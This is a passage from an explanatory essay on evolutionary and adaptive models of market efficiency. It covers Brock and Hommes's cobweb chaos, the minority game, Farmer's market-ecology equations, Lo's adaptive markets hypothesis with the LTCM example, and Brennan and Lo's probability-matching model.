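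*n* = exp[β(π₁ − *C*)] / (exp[β(π₁ − *C*)] + exp[βπ₀]).

Here π₁ is the latest season's profit with the perfect forecast, before paying for it, and π₀ is the profit with the free forecast. The number β, the "intensity of choice", measures how strongly farmers respond to a difference in profit. If β is zero, half of them buy the perfect forecast whatever it earns. If β is very large, nearly all of them choose whichever option did better in the latest season.

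Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, shows that with a straight supply line, π₁ − π₀ equals (*s*/2) × (change in price)², where *s* is the extra supply for each extra dollar of expected price. The perfect forecast is therefore worth a lot when the price swings, but when the price is steady it is worth nothing and still costs *C*, so most farmers stop buying it.

Unfortunately, the farmers who buy it are the ones who keep the price steady. Suppose the price is a little too high. Farmers who rely on last season's price grow too much, and the next price is too low. Then they grow too little. In Hommes's numerical example, supply responds 2.7 times as strongly to the price as demand does, so if everybody used the free forecast, each deviation would be 2.7 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. Farmers with the perfect forecast see the glut coming and grow less, which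 dampens the swing. With *C* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| β | Farmers who buy the forecast when the price is steady | Each season multiplies a small deviation by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.83 |
| 0.78 | 31% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.63 |

Once β exceeds about 0.78, the steady price is unstable. With β at 5, a price that starts 0.10 too high is 0.26 too low in the next season, then 0.68 too high, then 1.22 too low. After that last swing, the perfect forecast is worth 2.4 and costs 1, so more than 99% of farmers buy it, and the next price is within 0.001 of the steady one. They then see no reason to keep buying the forecast, and within about ten seasons the swings are large again. The cycle never repeats exactly, although nothing in the model is random. Brock and Hommes proved that this kind of chaos occurs for a range of values of β.

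If the forecast were free, half the farmers would use it even at the steady price, and the price would settle down no matter how strongly they switched. The price is therefore unstable only if the forecast has a cost and farmers switch strongly. Brock and Hommes's farmers respond to last season's profit, so they keep overshooting the kind of equilibrium Grossman and Stiglitz described.

The result also depends on which forecasts are available. *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations* (Branch, 2002) added a third forecast that adjusts gradually as new prices come in. If this forecast is free and gives enough weight to older prices, it can make the steady price stable again.

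In 1998 Brock and Hommes applied the same idea to shares. All traders know a share's fundamental value, the value of its expected future dividends, but some think that the price will stay away from it. If *x* is the gap between price and value, *r* the interest rate, and *n*ₕ the share of traders whose rule forecasts a gap of *f*ₕ next period, then today's gap satisfies

(1 + *r*)*x* = Σ *n*ₕ*f*ₕ.

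Suppose the interest rate is 1% a period. Trend-followers expect next period's gap to be 20% larger than last period's, and everyone else expects no gap. If 90% of traders follow the trend, the gap widens by about 7% a period, or 14% over two periods. That is fairly close to the 20% they expected, so their rule seems to work. If only 80% follow it, the gap shrinks by about 5% a period. A bubble can therefore last as long as enough traders follow the trend, and past profits affect how many do.

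### A crowded bar and the minority game

In 1994 Arthur published a simple problem that shows how a forecast can make itself wrong. People decide separately whether to spend the evening at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. They will enjoy it only if not too many others come. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect a quiet night, everybody does.

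In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced this to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. This roughly models a market where a trader does well by selling when most people want to buy. Players know only which side won in each of the last *m* rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history of that length. Each player has a few strategies, gives a point after each round to every strategy that would have picked the winning side, and uses the one with the most points.

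Suppose there are five players with two strategies each, and they remember two rounds. There are four possible histories, AA, AB, BA and BB. The last two winners were A and then B, and the strategies give these choices for that history:

| Player | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Player's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (3 points) | B (3 points) | A, by tossing a coin |
| 2 | A (4 points) | B (4 points) | A, by tossing a coin |
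| 3 | A (5 points) | A (2 points) | A |
| 4 | B (4 points) | A (1 point) | B |
| 5 | B (3 points) | B (2 points) | B |

Three players are on A and two on B, so players 4 and 5 win. Every strategy that gave B gains a point, including those that players 1 and 2 had but did not use. The second strategies of players 1 and 2 are now ahead. If they are still ahead the next time A is followed by B, players 1 and 2 will both choose B, as will players 4 and 5, and player 3 will win alone on A. Because B won after this history, too many players choose B the next time the same history occurs.

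The behaviour of larger games depends mainly on the ratio of possible histories to players, 2ᵐ/*N*, which is 4/5 = 0.8 here. When there are many players with two strategies each, the critical value is about 0.34. With 101 players, a memory of five rounds gives a ratio of 0.32, just below the critical value, and a memory of six rounds gives 0.63. Above the critical value, there are too few players to eliminate every pattern, so some histories still help to predict the winning side. Below it, as *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* explains, no information available to the strategies helps to predict the next minority.

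By that standard the crowded game is efficient, but its players can do badly. Many of them have similar strategies and change sides together, as players 1 and 2 did, so the winning side may be smaller than if everyone had tossed a coin. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players do better than coin-tossers when 2ᵐ⁺¹ is close to the total number of strategies they have. With two strategies each, that means a ratio of roughly one. Someone with a better memory may also be able to predict the crowded game. In the example, a player who remembered which side won the last time B followed A could have foreseen the rush to B and chosen A.

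Players in these games can only choose among the strategies they start with. When players can replace bad strategies, the ratio of histories to players still matters, but *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces* reports that its exact effect is different.

### Patterns that adaptation creates

Farmer and Lo, who discussed simulated markets in 1999, thought that evolving strategies tend to make a market more efficient, but that patterns fade slowly and new ones may appear in the meantime. In the models, new patterns can arise when people respond sensibly to past results, but so many respond at once that the results no longer hold. When Brock and Hommes's farmers stop paying for a forecast because the price is steady, the price starts to swing. When players of the minority game move to the side that won last time, they make it the losing side. Even in the corrected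 Santa Fe market, traders who revise every period leave errors that a simple statistical test can detect.

None of these models lets successful traders gain influence as A did in the betting market. A Santa Fe trader who has forecast well for 100,000 periods may be rich, but his money does not give him more influence on the price.

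## 1998–2002: trading strategies treated as competing populations

In 1998 J. Doyne Farmer circulated a model in which a strategy that makes money gains influence on the price. Farmer worked at Prediction Company, a trading firm in Santa Fe whose computers made all the decisions. In *Market force, ecology and evolution* (2002), he treated each trading strategy as a species and its capital as the species' population. A profitable strategy attracts capital and so moves prices more, which changes what every strategy in the market earns.

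### How orders move the price

Farmer's traders send in orders to buy or sell before they know what price they will get. When the orders don't balance, a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to take the other side, makes up the difference and moves the price in the direction of the imbalance:

log *P*ₜ₊₁ − log *P*ₜ = ω/λ + ξ.

Here *P* is the price, ω is the net order (total buy orders minus total sell orders), ξ is any price change that happens without trading, such as a reaction to news, and λ is the market's liquidity. If λ is $100 million, a net purchase of $1 million raises the price by 1%, and one of $10 million raises it by 10.5%.

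The rule follows from assuming that an order multiplies the price by a factor that depends only on the order's size, and that two orders in a row have the same effect as one order of their combined size. The factor for the combined order must then be the product of the two separate factors, and among increasing functions only exponentials have this property. Buying and then selling the same amount therefore returns the price to where it started.

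Farmer did not think the rule was accurate. Several studies of real markets had found that doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price. The rule also assumes that this effect is permanent and that buying and selling have equal and opposite effects, and it ignores the market maker's wish not to hold too much of one asset. Farmer defended it as the simplest reasonable approximation, and it let him work out by algebra results that had required simulation in earlier models.

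### Who earns money from whom

Under this rule, a trader who knows nothing useful loses money. If he buys $1 million of the asset, he pushes the price up by 1% and pays the higher price. When he sells, he pushes the price down by 1% and receives the lower price, so he loses about $10,000. With $2 million he would lose $40,000, because he would move the price twice as far on twice as much money. Traders call this cost market friction.

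To make a profit, he needs other people to push the price his way after he has bought. The average profit of strategy *j* is

(1/λ) Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ + μⱼ, where *G*ᵢⱼ = σᵢσⱼ [ρᵢⱼ(1) − ρᵢⱼ(0)].

The term *G*ᵢⱼ/λ is what strategy *j* earns because of strategy *i*. The two σs are the standard deviations of the strategies' positions (the amounts they hold). ρᵢⱼ(1) is the correlation between *i*'s position in one period and *j*'s position in the period before, and ρᵢⱼ(0) is the correlation within the same period. The last term, μⱼ, is *j*'s profit from dividends and from news that happens to favour it.

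So *j* earns money from *i* by holding today what *i* will hold tomorrow, and loses money by holding what *i* already holds. Farmer pointed out that the minority game includes only the second of these effects, since its players gain by differing from the majority but not by anticipating it.

Suppose a company trades on a fixed timetable for reasons unrelated to the price. It alternates between owning $1 million of a contract for two weeks and being short $1 million for two weeks. Being short means that it has sold contracts it doesn't own and will gain if the price falls. A speculator learns the timetable and takes positions in the same direction a week earlier. If λ is $100 million and his position is *c* million dollars, then in an average week the company's trades earn him $10,000 × *c* and friction costs him $10,000 × *c*².

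| Speculator's position | Average profit per week | Return per week |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $1,875 | 0.75% |
| $500,000 | $2,500 | 0.50% |
| $750,000 | $1,875 | 0.25% |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | 0% |

His gains grow in proportion to his position but the friction grows with its square, so his profit peaks and then falls. Farmer called the capital at the peak, $500,000 in this example, the strategy's carrying capacity. (Ecologists use the term for the largest population a habitat can support, which would be closer to the $1 million at which the profit runs out.)

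When the speculator holds $500,000, the company loses $15,000 a week. It would lose $10,000 of that to friction even without the speculator, whose trades cost it the other $5,000. The speculator gets $2,500 of the company's loss, and the market maker gets $12,500. In Farmer's terms, the speculator preys on the company, because he profits from the company's trades while his own reduce its profit. Two strategies compete if each lowers the other's profit. They can also raise each other's profits, which Farmer found surprising.

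Holders of the same strategy always compete. Their positions match, so ρ(0) between them is 1, while ρ(1) is below 1 unless they never trade. The *G* between them is therefore negative. In the simplest case of crowding, a second speculator learns the company's timetable. If both hold $250,000, together they move the price as much as one speculator with $500,000, and each earns $1,250 a week instead of $1,875.

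Farmer showed that trend followers are no exception, although many traders believe they are because other trend followers will buy after them and push the price up further. A trader who buys first and then persuades others to buy does profit from their purchases, but because they buy later, they are following a different strategy in the model.

### From profits to populations

In the next step, Farmer let profits change the amount of capital in each strategy:

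change in *c*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × (last period's profit) + γᵢ.

Here *c*ᵢ is the capital in strategy *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the rate at which profits turn into new capital, which can be greater than one because a good record also attracts outside investors' money. The term γᵢ is capital that arrives for reasons other than profit. The company in the example needs this capital because it can keep to its timetable only by covering its trading losses with income from its ordinary business.

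A strategy's position is its capital times the amount it holds per dollar of capital. Farmer put this into the profit formula and assumed that capital changes slowly enough for profits to average out in the meantime. The result is

d*c*ⱼ/d*t* = (*a*ⱼ/λ) Σᵢ *g*ᵢⱼ*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ*m*ⱼ*c*ⱼ + γⱼ.

Here *g*ᵢⱼ is *G*ᵢⱼ per dollar of capital in each of the two strategies, and *m*ⱼ is μⱼ per dollar of capital in strategy *j*. (Farmer's preprint leaves out the *a*ⱼ before *m*ⱼ, but his derivation requires it.)

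These are the generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, biologists' standard model of interacting populations. The product of two populations, such as wolves and deer, represents how often they meet, while the product of two strategies' capitals represents how much money one strategy's trades make or lose for the other. Biologists first used the equations to explain why the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall in cycles. Farmer's version can settle into a steady state, cycle or behave chaotically, and with *N* strategies it can have as many as 2ᴺ steady states.

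Assume that the company keeps its position at $1 million and that the speculator who follows the timetable reinvests everything he earns. His capital *c*, in millions of dollars, then grows by 0.01 × *c*(1 − *c*) a week. If he starts with $10,000, his capital grows at first by about 1% a week. After nearly nine years it passes $500,000, the size at which he earns the most. Because he keeps reinvesting, it continues to grow until it levels off at $1 million, where he earns nothing.

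In such a market, the market maker profits from the friction on everyone else's trades, so the other traders lose money as a group. Without dividends or new capital from outside, they would all eventually run out of money. Farmer compared people who trade for reasons other than profit to plants, which bring energy into an ecosystem, and speculators to animals, which live on that energy.

He also listed ways in which the comparison fails. Nothing in nature resembles a price that everybody sees at once. Animal species rarely interbreed, but a trader can combine any two strategies. People also invent strategies on purpose, so new ones probably appear much faster than they would through random mutation.

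Other physicists had already applied Lotka–Volterra equations to markets. *Market Ecology, Pareto Wealth Distribution and Leptokurtic Returns in Microscopic Simulation* describes a model that multiplies each trader's wealth by a random factor instead of tracking how trades affect the price. Farmer thought such uses of the equations were ad hoc, and he meant to provide the derivation they lacked.

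His derivation works best if each *g*ᵢⱼ stays roughly constant as capital moves. He expected these numbers to change slowly. But in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) found that in a market where the price balances supply and demand, they change so much that the simple equations are a poor approximation.

### How a market becomes more efficient

The equations describe a fixed set of strategies, but Farmer's account of efficiency also depends on new ones. It begins with a regime change that leaves predictable patterns in prices. Traders look for these patterns, but they have little data from the new regime and most of it is noise, so their strategies are imperfect. Some still make money, and as their capital grows, their trades shrink the patterns but also create new ones for others to find. Farmer thought that in a changing environment this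 process never has enough time to finish, so a market can become more efficient but never perfectly efficient.

Even a sensible strategy can create a pattern in prices. Suppose value investors, who buy when they think the price is below value, each hold an amount proportional to the gap. If their combined capital is a tenth of λ and the value suddenly rises by 10%, their buying raises the price by 1%. This narrows the gap slightly, so they sell a little and the price falls by 0.1%. After a few smaller corrections, the price settles about 0.9% above where it began. Most of the gap remains because the investors already hold as much as they want.

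Farmer could tie the price to value by modeling investors who buy only when the price is far below value and hold until the gap has closed or reversed. Even then, the price could stay above or below value for thousands of periods.

The small corrections make returns predictable. In this market each return has an autocorrelation of −0.1 with the one before it and +0.01 with the one before that. Trend followers buy after a rise, but their orders are filled one period later, so their profit depends on the second autocorrelation. Because it is positive, they make money as long as their capital is small. Trend followers also create a pattern, because their buying prolongs a rise for a while and their later selling produces a reversal of about the same strength. Other trend followers who react to shorter trends can then profit from this pattern.

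Farmer and Joshi's *The price dynamics of common trading strategies* describes a strategy as a device that feeds past prices and outside information into future prices, amplifying noise as it does so. Farmer's own paper includes a simulation that he and Joshi ran with 1,200 value investors and 1,200 trend followers. They used the dividends of the S&P index of American shares from 1889 to 1984 for the asset's value.

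They matched the two groups so that the negative autocorrelation caused by one cancelled the positive autocorrelation caused by the other. This market would have looked efficient in a simple test for autocorrelation. Yet the price sometimes stayed above or below value for decades, and anyone who could tell which group was about to become active could have predicted returns.

The strategies in the simulation are stylised, since real investors don't follow one fixed rule for a century. Farmer and Joshi also set the parameters to match the near-zero autocorrelation and the volatility of real prices, so reproducing those features isn't evidence for the model. The model also produced frequent extreme returns and clustered volatility, but many other simulated markets had done so by then.

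In principle, traders could remove the leftover patterns by learning more about one another. Farmer imagined a super-agent who knows every other trader's strategy and capital, and so can simulate the market and profit from its next move. A second super-agent who also knew about the first could profit from him too, and so on. Farmer conjectured that if everyone had such knowledge, prices would reach the rational-expectations value that economists assume. But he suspected that the strategies needed would be infinitely complex, and real traders try hard to keep their strategies secret. If research is expensive, he expected traders to specialise instead, so the market would contain many strategies that each exploit a few patterns.

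### Why it takes years

Farmer made rough estimates of how long a pattern should survive. Before traders put much money into a strategy, they want evidence that its profits are not luck. Let *S* be the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio (Farmer's version does not subtract the risk-free rate). After *t* years, its average profit should be about *S*√*t* standard deviations above what chance alone would produce, so it takes (2/*S*)² years to reach two standard deviations.

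| Sharpe ratio | Years to reach two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

Farmer wrote that traders generally consider a ratio of 1 good and a ratio of 2 excellent. A good strategy therefore needs about four years of testing. In practice it needs longer, because real returns have more extreme values than the calculation assumes and the market may change during the test. He thought this explained the rule of thumb that a fund needs a five-year record to attract large investments.

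Luck is harder to rule out when traders test many strategies. Farmer warned that someone who picks 20 strategies at random and tests them over four years has a good chance of finding one that passes by luck. If the strategies are independent and have normally distributed returns, the chance is about 37%, and with 100 strategies it is 90%. Requiring three standard deviations instead of two would cut the 37% to under 3%, but a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would then need nine years to pass.

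Capital also takes time to build up. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests everything would take about 30 years to turn $1 million into $1 billion. If outside investors add enough money for the fund to double every year, it takes about ten. From figures like these, Farmer concluded that markets take years to decades to become efficient.

Farmer returned to the estimate with John Geanakoplos in *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008). They calculate that it takes four years to discover a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and another four to build a live trading record that will convince investors, so at least eight years in all. They add that the pattern behind the strategy shrinks as people exploit it, which makes it harder for the next trader to detect. If the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, a newcomer needs 16 years of data instead of four.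 One of Prediction Company's trading signals was still strong enough to trade profitably after fading for 23 years.

These estimates assume that traders learn only from the strategy's past returns, but sometimes they have other evidence. For example, when banks first pooled mortgages and sold shares in the pool, a buyer could in principle have studied how the individual loans had performed before, though Farmer and Geanakoplos note that such data are hard to get. The estimates also depend heavily on the Sharpe ratio. With a ratio of 10, a strategy's returns would differ from chance by two standard deviations after about two weeks, so the more obvious a pattern is, the sooner it should disappear.

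### What remains of a pattern

Farmer also worked out what happens to a single pattern when somebody exploits it. Suppose the strategies already in the market make the price rise by an average of 2% on a certain Wednesday, and the average return on every other day is zero. A newcomer buys an amount *c* on Tuesday and sells it on Wednesday. His purchase raises Tuesday's price by *c*/λ. Provided his trades are small, Wednesday's average rise becomes

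2% − (1 − κ)*c*/λ.

κ, which Farmer called the price sensitivity, measures how the other traders respond on Wednesday to Tuesday's rise. Suppose they ignore it, so κ is zero, and λ is again $100 million. With $1 million, the newcomer cuts Wednesday's rise to 1% and makes $10,000. With $2 million, he removes Wednesday's rise and makes nothing. But the price now rises by 2% on Tuesday, so he has moved the pattern a day earlier instead of eliminating it.

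Trend followers make κ positive because they buy on Wednesday after seeing the price rise on Tuesday, which restores part of the rise that the newcomer's sale removes. Value investors make κ negative because they sell in response to the higher price. The newcomer needs $2.5 million to remove Wednesday's rise if κ is 0.2, but only $1.67 million if κ is −0.2. A newcomer who trades the most profitable amount leaves half of Wednesday's rise in both cases, and causes a new rise on Tuesday of 1.25% if κ is 0.2 or 0.83% if κ is −0.2.

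Farmer concluded that the patterns trend followers create are more resistant to efficiency than those value investors create. However, he calculated how much of a pattern remains, not how long it lasts. If the newcomer must build up his capital at 25% a year, the extra 50% he needs when κ is 0.2 would take him a little under two years, a modest delay compared with Farmer's other estimates.

Traders who maximise their profits also limit how efficient the market becomes. When κ is zero, a newcomer who accounts for his own effect on the price stops increasing his investment at $1 million, which leaves half the pattern in place. A newcomer who blindly reinvests his profits continues to $2 million and removes the pattern. Friedman had expected competition to favour firms that behave as profit maximisers, but in this case the market is more efficient when the trader does not maximise his profits.

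If *N* traders know about the pattern and each trades the amount that maximises his own profit, 1/(*N* + 1) of Wednesday's rise remains. (The preprint prints 1/*N*, which contradicts its own result for a single trader.) One trader leaves half, two leave a third, and nine leave a tenth. The nine earn $400 each. If they agreed to trade only $1 million between them, they would earn about $1,111 each, but each would then be tempted to trade a little more. Farmer compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who pursue their own interests all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The efficiency of the market therefore depends on how many traders have found the same pattern, even when all of them are equally skilled.

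Farmer was unsure whether profit maximisation or blind reinvestment better describes real traders. In his experience, even the best traders found it so hard to measure their effect on prices that they could easily misjudge the right amount of capital by a factor of two. In this example, a trader who accidentally used twice the most profitable amount would remove Wednesday's rise and earn nothing.

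## 2004–2024: Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis and the evolutionary model behind it

Farmer's equations track how capital moves between strategies, but they don't explain why an investor adopts a strategy or keeps following it after it stops making money. Andrew Lo started from the investor's behaviour in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), where he tried to reconcile economists who believed in efficient markets with behavioural economists, who had collected many examples of investors' overconfidence, overreaction and other biases. He argued that most of these biases are to be expected in people who use simple rules to adapt to a changing environment.

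### When to stop optimising

In the 1950s Herbert Simon had proposed that people "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option that is good enough because finding the best one would take too much time and thought. His critics asked how a person knows what is good enough. If she weighs the benefit of searching further against the time and thought it would take, she is optimising after all, and her calculation is harder than the original one. If she doesn't, the theory doesn't predict where she will stop.

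Lo's answer was trial and error. Suppose a used-car dealer has to decide how long to inspect each car before making an offer. If she keeps buying cars with hidden faults, she starts to inspect for longer. If rivals buy the good cars while she is still inspecting them, she speeds up. After a few hundred cars she inspects for about the right time, although she has never calculated it, and dealers who failed to adjust have gone out of business. This works only because she soon learns how each purchase turned out, whereas someone who buys a house every twenty years gets very little practice.

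Now suppose most of the cars on offer are electric, and the expensive fault is a worn battery, which her inspection doesn't detect. She follows the same rule and loses money. Lo preferred to call such behaviour "maladaptive" rather than irrational, and compared it to a fish flopping on dry land, since the same movements would help the fish escape a predator in water.

Lo's 2005 paper *Reconciling Efficient Markets with Behavioral Finance* broke the argument into six propositions. People act in their own interest, make mistakes, and learn from them. Competition drives them to adapt and innovate, natural selection determines who remains in the market, and together these processes determine how the market changes. The EMH shares only the first proposition, because it assumes that investors make no mistakes and so have nothing to learn.

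### Treasury notes and Renaissance paintings

Lo's "species" are groups of participants who behave similarly, such as pension funds, private investors, market makers and hedge funds. (Farmer's species are strategies, so a fund that changes strategy changes species in his model but not in Lo's account.) How much information prices reflect depends on the number and kinds of groups present and on how much profit they can compete for. Many groups compete for small profits in ten-year US Treasury notes, and prices reflect news very quickly. The market for Italian Renaissance paintings has few competitors and larger profits for anyone who knows more than others, so Lo expected it to be less efficient.

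The contrast is plausible but weak evidence for Lo's theory. All notes of one issue are identical, they trade constantly, and a trader who thinks they are overpriced can sell them short. A painting is unique, may stay off the market for decades, and cannot be sold short. Grossman and Stiglitz would also expect the notes to have the more informative price. A better test would follow one market as its participants changed.

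Lo kept the EMH as the limiting case of an unchanging environment, in which people have had time to adapt their rules and competition has removed those who could not. How close a market gets to this limit depends on how fast its participants adapt compared with how fast their environment changes. If Farmer was right that a market needs years to decades to become efficient, a market that gets new laws or technology every few years will stay well short of the limit.

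Even a completely stable environment may not make a market efficient. In Brock and Hommes's model, farmers keep switching between forecasts for ever, although nothing outside their market changes. In the betting market, the price can settle at the wrong value if nobody holds the right belief. So a market in a stable environment approaches the efficiency described by the EMH only if somebody finds the right strategy and the participants' reactions don't keep disturbing the price.

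### Five implications

Lo drew five conclusions for people who manage money:

1. The reward for taking risk changes over time, because it depends on who is in the market and what they have been through. Investors who lost heavily when the technology bubble burst in 2000 were more likely to leave, so those who remained had a different attitude to risk.
2. Opportunities for abnormal profit do arise. They disappear as traders exploit them, but new ones appear as some groups of investors die out, others enter, and business conditions change.
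3. A strategy can stop working and later recover. Lo's example was risk arbitrage, which bets on whether announced takeovers will go through. It had done badly since 2001 because there were few takeovers, and he expected it to recover when they did. He thought that efficiency rises and falls too, and illustrated this with a chart of rolling autocorrelation.
4. Investment managers who want steady returns need to innovate. Someone who can use several strategies is less likely to be ruined when conditions change than someone who holds a fixed amount of risk and waits for the reward.
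5. Survival is what finally matters. Profit and utility are relevant, but selection works on who is still in business.

The third conclusion separates Lo's view most clearly from the usual account of efficiency, in which competition removes an opportunity permanently. The first is less distinctive because, as Lo acknowledged, the reward for risk also varies in models with fully rational investors if their tastes change. He added that past losses and investors' departures from the market shape those tastes. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel later found evidence for part of this in *Depression Babies* (2011), a study of American household surveys. People who had lived through poor stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares.

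Lo applied the argument to the financial crisis in *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (2012). He argued that from the mid-1930s to the mid-2000s, American markets were stable enough for the simple rule of buying and holding a mix of shares and bonds to work well. In a less stable period, he advised investors to adjust their holdings as volatility changes. For example, an investor who divides his money between shares and cash and wants a standard deviation of 10% a year should hold half in shares when their volatility is 20% and a quarter when it is 40%. If many investors follow that rule, they will all sell at the same time when volatility rises, and their selling will become part of the market conditions in which the rule has to work.

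### The failure of Long-Term Capital Management

Lo's main example of a strategy that made money, failed and then recovered came from Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund started in 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, was a former bond trader at Salomon Brothers, and its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices. A newly issued thirty-year Treasury bond, for example, usually costs slightly more than one issued some months earlier, because it is easier to trade. The fund bought the older bond and sold the newer one short. As the newer bond aged, it lost this advantage and the two prices converged.

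The profit on each trade was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily, and its assets were more than 25 times its capital. It earned over 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. Other funds and banks copied its trades, which narrowed the price gaps, and in 1997 it earned about 17%. At the end of that year, it returned $2.7 billion to its investors because it had too few good trades for the money.

In August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors around the world bought whatever was safest and easiest to sell, which widened the price gaps between similar assets that Long-Term Capital Management had bet would narrow. Borrowing magnified the fund's losses. A fund with assets worth 25 times its capital loses half of that capital if the assets fall 2% relative to what it has sold short. Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital in August.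 In late September, at the prompting of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion and took over the fund.

In Lo's interpretation, investors who wanted liquidity had for years paid the hedge funds to do without it. In the autumn of 1998, demand for liquidity suddenly grew so large that the funds could not withstand it. Many closed or lost their investors, and few new ones opened. Over the next few years, returns on the strategy improved and such funds reappeared.

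Other theories explain the collapse at least as well. De Long and colleagues had shown in 1990 that fear of a mispricing widening keeps traders from correcting it. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny added that clients often withdraw their money after losses, so a fund may have to abandon a trade just when it is most attractive. Neither explanation relies on evolution. Lo's theory helps more in explaining the recovery, in which a strategy becomes profitable again after competitors leave. But investors may also have demanded a higher return for holding bonds that had proved so hard to sell. The joint hypothesis problem therefore affects the evidence that strategies revive as well as the evidence that markets are efficient.

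### What would count against the hypothesis

Lo described his theory as qualitative. It doesn't predict how efficient a market will be, how much a strategy's return will fall, or when it will recover. This makes it too easy to fit to events, because a strategy's profits can be explained as adaptation to its environment and its losses as the result of a change in that environment. Fama had criticised vague alternatives to market efficiency in *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance* (1998), arguing that only a specific model of how prices form, which evidence could reject, can replace it. He was writing about behavioural finance, six years before Lo's paper, but his criticism also applies to the AMH.

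The EMH is not testable by itself either, because of the joint hypothesis problem, but that doesn't make the AMH any more testable.

Another objection is that evolution may be unnecessary to explain changes in efficiency, because existing theories already allow for them. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices become more informative when research becomes cheaper. Changes in the reward for risk can also make returns more or less predictable, and John Cochrane argued in *Discount Rates* (2011) that such changes account for nearly all the variation in the ratio of share prices to dividends.

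Unlike Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the AMH predicts that a market's history affects how informative its prices are. In their equilibrium, two markets with the same research costs, the same noise and equally cautious traders have equally informative prices. According to Lo, the two could differ for years if one had just lost half its experienced traders, or if a new law had just made its traders' rules obsolete. If researchers compared many such pairs and found that the recent past made no difference, the AMH would add nothing to Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

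Other results would also contradict Lo's hypothesis. One is that a strategy's returns don't recover after most of the capital leaves it, even though the source of its profits is still there. Another is that old trading rules work as well as before on the day after exchanges change how they match orders. Researchers would have to measure the change in capital or environment directly, because inferring it from the strategy's returns would make the argument circular. They would also have to say in advance how long a recovery should take, because otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could always ask for more time. Lo's theory doesn't specify how long, although estimates like Farmer's could provide a rough figure.

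### Why selection can favour mixed behaviour

Lo's formal work on the subject is narrower and models the behaviour that selection produces when nobody thinks. He developed the model with Thomas Brennan, then a law professor at Northwestern University. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) models creatures that live for one season, make one choice, reproduce and die. Each creature chooses action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise, and its offspring inherit *f*.

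Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, illustrate the model with nests. A nest in the valley produces three offspring in a sunny season, but in a rainy one it floods and produces none. A nest on the plateau produces three offspring in rain and none in sun. Three seasons out of four are sunny, and every nest has the same weather. A creature that always chooses the valley has the most offspring on average, 2.25 per season, but a family that always does so will die out the first time it rains.

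A large family in which each member chooses the valley with a probability of 75% always has about a quarter of its nests on the plateau. Its size is multiplied by 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 in a sunny season and by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 in a rainy one. Over three sunny seasons and one rainy one, it therefore grows by a factor of 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.75 ≈ 8.54, or 1.71 per generation. The table gives the same calculation for other families, and its last column covers a climate in which only one season in four is sunny.

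| Chance of choosing the valley | Growth factor in a sunny season | Growth factor in a rainy season | Typical growth per generation, 75% sun | Typical growth per generation, 25% sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 0 | extinct | extinct |
| 90% | 2.70 | 0.30 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.99 | 1.71 |

In general, if the probability of sun is *p* and a successful nest produces *m* offspring, the average logarithm of the growth factor is

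log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

Its slope is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* = *p*. So the fastest-growing family chooses each site as often as that site succeeds. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it had long puzzled economists because it leaves the individual with less money or fewer offspring. The mathematics is the same as for the betting market, with offspring in place of dollars.

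Brennan and Lo ran a simulation that started with ten creatures of each kind. Those that always chose the valley numbered 15,943,230 after 13 generations and were extinct after 14. Those that chose it 75% of the time reached about 174 million after 25 generations. (The two can't be compared season by season, because the numbers imply that each kind had its own weather.)

### Shared risks and near-total losses

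The result depends on the weather being the same for everyone. If each nest had its own weather, about three quarters of the valley nests would succeed in any season and the rest would flood. A large family that always chose the valley would then grow by a factor of about 2.25 every generation, with almost no risk of extinction, and would outgrow all the others. Selection would favour the choice that is best for the individual. Brennan and Lo concluded that apparently irrational behaviour comes from risks that a whole population shares.

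The best *f* also depends on how bad the bad outcome is. If a nest at the wrong site produces half an offspring on average instead of none, their general formula gives a best *f* of 85%. If it produces one offspring, the best *f* is 100%, so the family should always choose the valley. With these odds, mixing helps only if a wrong choice is close to fatal. Most investments don't lose nearly everything in a bad year, but a fund that borrows as much as Long-Term Capital Management did can lose nearly all its own capital through a small loss on its bonds.

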